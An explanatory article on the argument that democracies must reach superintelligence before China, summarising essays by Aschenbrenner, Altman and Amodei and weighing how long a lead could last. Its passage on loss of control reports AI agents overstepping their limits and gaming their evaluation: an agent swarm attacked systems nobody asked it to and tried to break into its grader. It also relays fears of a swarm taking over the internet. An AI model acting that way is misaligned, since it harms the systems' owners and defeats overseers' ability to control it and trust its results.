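# The argument that democracies must reach superintelligence before China to secure a free long-term future

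## Background: the race with China and the hope of a lasting democratic victory

Several leading figures in American artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that the United States and its democratic allies must build the most powerful AI systems before China does. Some add that winning this race could keep democracies ahead for a very long time, perhaps permanently, and so secure a free future for the world.

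How long a victory would last matters because racing is risky. A country in a hurry has less time to check that its AI systems are safe, and it gives its rival a reason to speed up as well. It may even provoke a conflict. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a breakthrough, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could. Such risks might be worth taking for a settlement that protected free government for centuries, but they are much harder to justify for a lead of eight months. If China could make its own victory permanent, though, even a short democratic lead would be valuable for preventing that.

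Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

### The main texts

The argument developed in a few texts, most of them written by current or former employees of AI companies.

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), *Situational Awareness*. A series of essays on superintelligence and national security.
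- July 2024: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* An opinion article in *The Washington Post* on democratic and authoritarian AI.
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*. An essay on what could go well with AI, including a plan for an "entente" of democracies.
- October 2024: Max Tegmark, *The Hopium Wars*. A hostile reply to Amodei by a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
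- January 2025: Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. An essay on Chinese AI progress and American chip restrictions.
- January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*. A companion to the 2024 essay, on the dangers of AI.
- June 2026: Amodei, an essay urging policymakers to catch up with the speed of AI progress.
- September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A call to slow the improvement of AI models.

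Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development during 2026. In January he considered it essentially impossible, since autocracies would press on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he asked AI companies to slow down in an essay on 12 September, and that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. Amodei still wrote, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he wanted democracies to slow down only by as much as American companies lead. In November he published a second part of the essay, which also revealed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails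 in new essay*.

### The technical terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Tegmark takes this definition from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. For example, the same AGI could replace an accountant, a programmer or a historian without anyone rebuilding it for each job.

Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", for which he sets a higher bar in some respects. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies matters to the race as much as the intelligence of each one, because a single AI engineer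 of Nobel quality would be useful to an army, but several million working on missile defence might change the balance of power.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It would outperform people in areas such as weapons design, hacking and persuasion by the kind of margin chess programs have had over world champions for about two decades. Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on superintelligence, while Amodei's requires only powerful AI. Amodei also expects physical limits, such as the time it takes to build hardware or run an experiment, to slow even a very intelligent system.

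An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Each improved AI does the research better than the last, so each round of improvement may take less time, unless something else runs short, such as chips or time for experiments. Many writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement. According to Semafor's *anthropic calls for ai development slowdown to ensure safety*, Anthropic has described an early form of it in its own work, in which its model Claude writes most of the company's code, proposes research directions and solves open-ended problems. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason.

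Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. By published estimates, OpenAI used 2,000 to 10,000 times as many calculations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, as it did to train GPT-2, released in 2019. Developers keep buying more compute because of what they call scaling laws. Under these laws, according to Amodei, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a country can run.

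The United States and some of its allies use export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rules that the US government issued in October 2022 cut China off from the A100 and H100, the chips from the American company Nvidia that AI developers then most wanted. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of chipmaking machines. The US government has since revised its rules several times, and Amodei wants them to be strict. Futurism reports that he said selling Nvidia's AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

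Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. In a partial case in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over the entire internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Tegmark is much less hopeful. He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country finishes first will probably lose control of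 what it has built, which would mean that neither side wins the race.

### An entente, 1991 and the end of history

An entente is an understanding between states that stops short of a full alliance. The best-known example is the Entente Cordiale of 1904, in which Britain and France settled their disputes over Egypt, Morocco and other territories without promising to fight for each other. Britain reached a similar settlement with Russia in 1907, and since France and Russia were already allies, the three became known as the Triple Entente. In 1914 they went to war together against Germany and Austria-Hungary.

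Amodei took the name from the title of a then forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military. He uses it for a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, a programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. According to Tegmark, some who favour the strategy call it "hegemony" or "crush China" in private.

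The year 1991 symbolizes the West's victory in the Cold War. In January and February, a coalition under American command drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, with a ground campaign that lasted a hundred hours. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe, dissolved in July. In December the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states, and the United States remained the only superpower.

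The Soviet collapse of 1991 is an imperfect model for a victory in AI. The Soviet Union broke up because of economic decline, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and its republics' demands for independence, and no foreign power imposed terms on it. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and the Communist Party continued to govern China. The columnist Charles Krauthammer welcomed American primacy but called it "the unipolar moment" and thought other powers would equal the United States in perhaps a generation.

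The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the period its most famous idea in his 1989 essay, *The End of History?*, and his 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*. Following the German philosopher Hegel, he used "history" to mean the long contest between rival ideas about how to organise a society. He argued that liberal democracy, meaning elected government with individual rights and a market economy, was the last serious contender. Hereditary monarchy had lost its legitimacy, fascism had been defeated in the Second World War, and communism was failing. Fukuyama saw no other system with a comparable appeal to people around the world. He accepted that dictatorships could survive and wars could break out, though critics often took him to mean that wars and great events were over.

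Fukuyama had two main reasons for thinking this would hold. Modern science pushes countries towards industrial market economies, because those that resist fall behind in wealth and war. People also want others to recognise them as equals, and he thought only democracy offers this to every citizen. He later conceded that there was force in the objection that history cannot end while science goes on, because new technology may change the conditions under which people live and govern. He had biotechnology in mind, but the same objection applies to AI.

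Amodei uses the phrase "eternal 1991" for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand and Fukuyama's hopes come true. He acknowledges that liberal democracy has not finally triumphed and that trade with China did not make it liberal, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. Fukuyama expected liberal democracy to prevail because people would find it more legitimate than the alternatives, whereas Amodei's entente would rely partly on military superiority. A government that gives way to a stronger opponent may not have changed its views, but Amodei hopes that persuasion would follow as living standards rise and censorship becomes harder to enforce.

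### The size of the future

Some philosophers think that a permanent outcome, good or bad, outweighs almost everything else. The best-known calculation is in *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He supposed that humanity's descendants might one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly ten trillion stars. If an average star supported ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, more than ten trillion times the Earth's present population. Each second of delay in settling it would lose about 10¹⁴ possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that avoiding catastrophe matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste at most one per cent of the available time, while a catastrophe that ended humanity's prospects would waste all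 of it. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom's category of existential risk covers human extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails what humanity could become, which would include a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

Many philosophers reject one premise of this calculation, that the loss of people who would otherwise have existed counts in the same way as harm to people who do exist. Accepting the premise is not by itself a reason to race China, because permanent tyranny and a permanent loss of control to AI would both be disasters on Bostrom's scale. If the two are equally bad, a race that raises the chance of losing control by one percentage point is worth running only if it lowers the chance of permanent tyranny by more than one percentage point.

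The advocates of the race argue on a scale of years, decades and perhaps centuries, not galaxies. Amodei concentrates on the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and he wants to avoid a science-fiction tone, giving space exploration as one example. Aschenbrenner wrote that the race would settle whether freedom and democracy survive for the next century "and beyond". The exception is Amodei's word "eternal", which he presents as the optimistic case.

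## The three versions of the argument made in 2024

Within five months of one another, Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei each published an argument that democracies must stay ahead of China. They start from different premises and want democracies to do different things with the lead, but later writers often treat their arguments as one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei both tie a more democratic world to democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, and it quotes Aschenbrenner to sum up the view. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites all three when it describes the United States' choice between seeking an advantage on its own and setting up a system of control that includes China.

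### Aschenbrenner: a national project and a two-year lead

Most of the 165 pages of Aschenbrenner's essays forecast how AI will improve. He considered AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and expected superintelligence soon afterwards, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He draws his political conclusions in two late chapters, "The Free World Must Prevail" and "The Project".

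The argument in *Situational Awareness* begins with military power. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with strengths elsewhere. Aschenbrenner thinks this would not work with superintelligence, because superintelligence would speed up the invention of every other weapon. Its owner could put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work and go through a century of military progress in less than ten years. If the twentieth century had moved at that speed, he writes, an army with horses and rifles would have had tanks within a couple of years, nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and stealth and precision weapons soon after.

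Aschenbrenner expects industry to follow. Once robots could do physical work, output might grow by tens of per cent a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year, for instance, would be almost fourteen times larger after ten years, while a rival growing at 3 per cent would be only about a third larger. The leader would then have more weapons as well as better ones, and he imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

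Nuclear weapons are the usual reason even a very strong country cannot dictate terms to Russia or China. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would remove that protection. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones could cross the border and sabotage the weapons before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. Whoever led in superintelligence would then have a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose terms on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.

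He thinks a lead of one to three years would be enough for this, and he compares the outcome to the coalition's defeat of Iraq in 1991. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough, because one side could have systems far beyond human ability while the other still had roughly human-level ones. Superhuman hacking alone might shut down an older military. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress, but he doubts that a decisive advantage would require anything miraculous.

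This makes the race urgent only if China has a chance of winning it. Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms, though he agreed that Chinese models were at best comparable with those of second-tier American companies. Many people in 2024 thought China had no chance, because the leading companies were American or British and export controls had cut China off from the best chips.

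He began with chips, which China could already make with a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. But manufacturing is a small part of what a data centre costs. He put production, memory and packaging at less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors at 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the cost of making the chips would raise the total bill by less than a quarter. He left open how many such chips China could produce.

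Electricity worried him more. The largest training cluster he foresaw would cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American capacity had hardly grown. He blamed permits and environmental reviews that can delay a project for ten years.

The theft matters because Aschenbrenner credits at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. He expected that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms would be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought the companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. Some people reply that stolen methods are useless without the practical know-how of the engineers who developed them. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese developers already know how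 to train large models, and that someone could explain the missing ideas in an hour-long phone call.

A spy could also steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without training it. If China stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner compares China to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

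He then argues that if the Chinese Communist Party won, it might make its rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on other people, including soldiers who can refuse to shoot and generals who can plot against them. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could end this dependence. Robot soldiers and police would obey one person, while AI systems assessed every citizen for signs of dissent and near-perfect lie detectors exposed the disloyal. No past dictatorship was permanent, but one with these tools would face neither coups nor popular uprisings. The result would be lock-in, in which a political order or set of values cannot be dislodged for centuries or longer.

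He fears the party in particular because of its record. He cites the tens of millions who died under Mao Zedong, the internment of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of a free Hong Kong, mass surveillance, Xi Jinping's rule for life and the threat to Taiwan. He concedes that he does not know the party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. But he does not want to rely on that, given how such governments have behaved before. He defends democracy mainly for its ability to correct its own mistakes.

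A lead would also give the leading country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner expects serious difficulty in controlling superintelligence, and he thinks the leader may need to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its compute from improving AI's capabilities to making it trustworthy. A country two years ahead could do this and still finish first, but a country only two months ahead would probably continue despite the risk, for fear of what its rival was about to build. He therefore wants a lead of about two years.

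Aschenbrenner calls the idea of gaining the same time through a treaty fanciful. He argues that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a government that cheated by building a few more gained very little. He thinks a lead of a few months in AI might be decisive, so a government that cheated could win outright before anyone caught up. He wants the United States to get clearly ahead before it offers China a deal.

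#### The government takes over

In the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He describes his main claim as a forecast, not a recommendation, but he also argues at length that nothing else would work. He thinks no private company can keep out a major power's spies without help from the intelligence services. He also does not want a chief executive to command what would be the world's most powerful weapon, because that person might be able to overthrow the government. Finally, he argues that competing companies would find it hard to agree on a pause for safety, whereas a single project could decide to use part of its lead for one.

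He also considers the opposite policy, in which developers publish their models for anyone to use. He thinks this would give superintelligence to every terrorist group and to China, which could then outbuild the United States.

Aschenbrenner imagines the project resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the firms that own the data centres. The government would not need to nationalise the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials, because Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Once the danger had passed, private companies would develop the civilian uses.

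Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about uranium in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner also points to Covid-19, which officials were still dismissing in the weeks before March 2020. The country then quickly shut down, and Congress approved trillions of dollars.

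Aschenbrenner would have the United States work with an inner alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He would include Britain because DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their role in making chips, and the NATO countries for their industry. He hopes the allies would also act as a check on how the United States used superintelligence. A wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

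Part of this soon appeared in official advice to Congress. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. By July 2026 the government was intervening in the release of new models. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners, and that Anthropic had briefly withdrawn two models after an order from the Commerce Department. These measures fell well short of a national project, since the companies still built and owned the models.

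Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". In his closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he contrasts it with the views of two groups he considers unserious. One group wants to pause AI indefinitely and ignores the authoritarian threat, and the other wants faster progress and denies that the technology is dangerous. He thinks the risks are manageable if competent people take them seriously. He writes that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first."

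### Altman: democratic AI or authoritarian AI

*Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman's *Washington Post* article presented control of AI as a choice between two futures. Either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. The United States was ahead, but he warned that its rivals would spend enormous sums to overtake it. As evidence of their ambition, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's aim of leading in AI by 2030, which its government set out in a 2017 plan.

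His fears are more ordinary than Aschenbrenner's. In the passages that Axios (2024) quotes, he predicts that authoritarian governments would keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves to hold on to power. If they took the lead, they would force American and other companies to hand over their users' data. They would also spy on their own citizens in new ways and build more advanced cyberweapons to use against other countries. A government could do all of this with AI well short of superintelligence.

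Altman's remedy was a coalition under American leadership, with four steps for government and industry:

1. Security. Companies and the government would develop better defences for data centres, to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data.
2. Infrastructure. The country would build many more data centres and power plants. Altman argued from the history of the internet, in which early investment in fibre-optic and other cables kept the United States at the centre of digital technology for decades. He also wanted to train a new generation of researchers and engineers.
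3. Commercial diplomacy. Washington would make clear how it meant to apply export controls and rules on foreign investment. It would also help to settle which chips, training data and software other countries could keep in the data centres they were building.
4. Global rules. New institutions would set standards for developing and using AI, and would help poorer countries to share in it.

The fourth step could take several forms. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) lists an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and a fund that countries committed to safe AI would pay into. Altman also mentioned the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of addresses. The American government established it in 1998, showing how a country with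 an early lead can shape the rules that others later use.

Altman gave private companies a much larger part than Aschenbrenner did. He credited the American lead to a political system that leaves companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to invent and build. He wanted the government to help protect that work, make room for the power plants and negotiate with other countries. Speaking to Axios, he also asked US states to do more about power, water and manufacturing. Aschenbrenner agreed with him about security and electricity but thought that start-ups should not develop superintelligence, which he compared to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

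In the published excerpts, Altman does not set out terms for China or say how long a democratic lead would last. In July 2026 he developed the idea of global rules by proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, assess AI's risks and share the technology with countries and companies that followed the rules, SiliconANGLE reports. He argued that no single country should dominate AI, and that rival powers had governed dangerous technologies together before. This proposal leaves more room for cooperation with opponents than the two futures he described in 2024.

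### Amodei: the entente and the "eternal 1991"

Amodei discusses international politics only in the fourth of his essay's five main sections, after describing what powerful AI could do for physical health, mental health and poverty. Even if AI delivers those benefits, he does not expect peace and democracy to follow automatically. More capable researchers improve medicine for everyone, but AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it would give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance.

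He divides the problem into the contest between countries and the struggle for democracy inside each one. Between countries, he wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. His reasons are that democracies must avoid being at the mercy of authoritarian states and should be able to prevent human rights abuses inside them. He calls authoritarian rule backed by AI "too terrible to contemplate".

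Under Amodei's entente plan, the coalition would first seek an advantage, even a temporary one, by securing its own sources of chips, expanding its computing quickly, and blocking or delaying its opponents' access to chips and the machines that make them.

The coalition would then use its lead to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which he calls the carrot, to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy.

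The offer to share AI's benefits with countries that join the coalition could be very attractive if Amodei is right about those benefits. He guesses that perhaps half of the health gains from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which was about $2,000 when he wrote, would grow about sixfold in ten years and reach China's 2024 level. A government that stayed outside the coalition would have to explain to its citizens why they were missing out on these gains.

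Amodei expects the offer to isolate the coalition's worst opponents, because each country that joined would leave them with fewer partners and less reason to hold out. Eventually they would do better to accept the same bargain as everyone else and stop competing with the democracies, so that they receive the benefits and avoid a war with a stronger enemy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises this as authoritarian countries converting to liberal democracy in exchange for AI's economic benefits. Amodei's terms are looser, since he asks the worst opponents only to give up the competition and leaves their change of government to slower forces at home.

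If the coalition succeeded, democracies would be strong enough that no autocracy could conquer, sabotage or undermine them. Amodei adds that they "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", which could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991". He warns that the strategy would be very difficult because it would need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and extraordinary wisdom about when to threaten and when to share. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security.

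Amodei also hopes that once democracies control the most powerful AI, the technology may begin to favour democracy inside every country. Democratic governments could counter the propaganda of autocracies and offer people information and AI services that their rulers had no technical means to block. He thinks the democracies would probably not need propaganda of their own, because open access to information would be enough.

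Repressive governments survive partly because each citizen who opposes them cannot tell how many others do. Amodei mentions Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about ways to overcome this problem. Amodei imagines every dissident carrying an AI that is even better at this than Popović. He also expects better health, education and living standards to reduce support for authoritarian leaders. All of this would be gradual, and he stresses that success is not assured.

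He also wants democracies to improve. AI might make court decisions more consistent, help citizens find common ground, and make sure people receive the public services they are legally entitled to. A better democracy would be easier to defend and more attractive to copy.

Amodei's final reason for hope is his belief that simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and personal freedom add up over time in a way that destructive impulses do not. These intuitions tend to lead people towards democracy and the rule of law, though he calls this a statistical tendency and does not claim that it is inevitable. He takes the argument partly from *The Player of Games*, a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a visitor from a free and generous civilisation defeats the emperor of a brutal one at the emperor's own game.

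### The authors' interests and a comparison

All three men had something to gain if governments listened to them. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund when he published his essays, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. Transformer reported that by 2026 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all profit from the building programme he called for. Altman's company, OpenAI, needs huge amounts of data centre capacity and electricity. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to present the AI industry as a "national champion" that deserves public support. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, and the export controls he favours make it harder for them to catch up.

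These interests are a good reason to check the claims carefully, but they do not show whether the arguments are sound.

The three versions also differ in how much must be true for them to hold. Altman's requires only that authoritarian governments would misuse a lead in AI. Amodei's also requires that the lead bring military superiority and benefits valuable enough to win over other countries. Aschenbrenner's requires that superintelligence arrive soon and overcome even nuclear weapons.

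| | Aschenbrenner | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The US government, through a national project with AI companies and close allies | A US-led coalition, with private companies building the technology | A coalition of democracies, working closely with AI companies |
| What winning consists of | Reaching superintelligence about two years ahead of China, with a decisive military advantage | Keeping "democratic AI" ahead and setting the world's rules for it | A clear advantage in powerful AI, military superiority and a growing circle of supporters |
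| Offer to China | Non-interference and peaceful benefits in return for limits on superintelligence, once the US is clearly winning | No specific terms in the published excerpts | Benefits and no war, if it stops competing with democracies |
| How long the result lasts | No fixed term for a democratic victory, though a dictator's victory could be permanent | No length of time in the published excerpts | Perhaps only temporary at first, possibly durable, and at best an "eternal 1991" |

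## A temporary lead, a durable advantage and a permanent order are different claims

An "eternal 1991" would require a lead in AI, an advantage that lasts after the lead ends, and a political order that lasts after both have ended. Writers for and against the race often move from one of these to the next without distinguishing them.

A lead is the time it takes one side to match the other's best AI. If an American company finishes a model in January 2027 and a Chinese company matches it in January 2028, the American lead was one year. A durable advantage is superiority that persists after the rival has had time to reach the leader's original position. In the example, China has everything by January 2028 that America had a year earlier, so America has a durable advantage only if it is still clearly stronger then and afterwards. A permanent order is one that has reached lock-in, so nobody can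 dislodge it for centuries or longer.

A lead does not guarantee a durable advantage. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949, but by the 1970s the two were roughly equal in nuclear strength. A durable advantage does not guarantee a permanent order either. After the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Britain had the strongest navy in the world for about a century, even as wooden sailing ships gave way to steam and steel. In 1922 it agreed by treaty to let the United States have an equal number of battleships.

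A permanent order may not need a lead. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a North Korea whose AI was much worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep its rulers in power. If that is possible, a permanent dictatorship could arise even in a country that came last in the race, and the people living under it would not be freed simply because democracies won.

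The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that AI systems double in capability every year, on some measure, and that China follows the same path as the United States one year behind. American systems are then twice as capable as Chinese ones. If AI begins to do AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same one-year lead makes American systems 2¹², or 4,096, times as capable. If progress later slows to one doubling every five years, the one-year lead makes them only about 1.15 times as capable. Amodei told Patel that he expects models to keep improving, but he wondered how much this would matter once AI had, for instance, solved human biology. A lead might matter little at that stage.

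### The lead itself would be short

Amodei has never promised a long lead in AI models. In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years was not feasible and that the United States should aim for two. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that denying chips to autocracies could slow them by a few years at most, because given more time they will build their own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, puts the existing gap at several months or more and proposes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. "Lock in" has a much weaker meaning there than "lock-in" has in debates about the long-term future.

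One reason to expect short leads is that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls quickly. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guesses that it falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $60 million two years later. He thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, for much less money, and that this was roughly what the trend predicted. A country therefore cannot expect to keep any particular level of AI to itself for long. For a durable advantage, it must either stay ahead with newer models or make use of the older ones before its rival can match them.

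Two estimates suggest that China could need a decade or more to catch up in chips. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in *The Wall Street Journal*. The article quotes the head of ASML, the largest maker of chipmaking machines, as expecting export restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind in manufacturing the best chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put Nvidia about four years ahead of its Chinese competitor Huawei and guessed that the gap would close over ten or twenty years.

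A long lead in chips can coexist with a short lead in AI because Chinese developers don't rely only on Chinese chips. Anthropic lists three ways around the shortage: smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Amodei also considers the later years of the chip lead nearly irrelevant. He told Schneider that the critical years would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and that 10 to 15 years was "like an eternity" in AI.

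### What might outlast the lead

The *Wall Street Journal* article makes the boldest claim about time. Amodei and Pottinger tell the incoming Trump administration that it could gain a "historic advantage", and write that whoever advances most in the next four years will be much stronger "in the decades that follow". Their reason, given in a single clause, is that gains from AI will probably compound, but they do not explain why China's gains would not also compound. An advantage lasting decades is also not a permanent one, and a "much stronger position" could mean a richer economy as easily as military supremacy.

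Amodei was more careful a few weeks later, just after DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be bipolar, because both China and the United States would have such AI. If it could not, the world would be unipolar, "at least temporarily", because only the United States and its allies would have it.

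Amodei wrote that it was "unclear whether the unipolar world will last". But because AI can help to make smarter AI, he saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He had used the same verb in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It comes from gambling, where a parlay stakes the winnings of one bet on the next, and it fits because a country that wins the race to powerful AI has to win again before its advantage is durable.

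In a footnote, Amodei says he wants to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, but also wants them to share in AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* attributes a broader claim to him, describing his position as an ultimatum between an all-powerful American AI that dominates the world and an all-powerful Chinese one.

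His account of the bipolar world gives a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would settle the contest. He thinks China might pull far ahead even if the two countries had equally good AI, because it could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and has a large industrial base. If those advantages could decide a contest between countries with equal AI, they might also make up for being a year or two behind. Anthropic similarly concedes in the *2028* paper that China could overcome weaker models by putting AI to use faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

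By January 2026 Amodei was more worried about who would benefit from a lasting advantage. *The Adolescence of Technology* warns of a "runaway advantage", in which recursive self-improvement lets the leader extend its lead and become hard to catch. He wants to prevent any authoritarian country from reaching that point first. Yet in the same essay he says democracies could gain only a few extra years, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

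In this argument, a Chinese lead could become insurmountable, while a democratic lead only buys time. Caution explains part of the difference, because even a small chance of permanent tyranny is worth preventing. Amodei suggested another reason when he told Patel that "the other side is always catching up" and that democracies would be unwilling to take some extreme actions to stop it. If a dictatorship would take them, it could make a victory last more easily than a democracy could. That strengthens the case for keeping China from winning, but it also gives less reason to expect a democratic victory to last.

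The *2028* paper seems mixed on whether a lead would last. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage". In its favourable scenario for 2028, however, the American lead is growing and a "self-reinforcing cycle" has begun. The lead attracts more partners to the United States and its allies, which expands both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules. The best researchers also move to where the most advanced work is. All of this strengthens the lead and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

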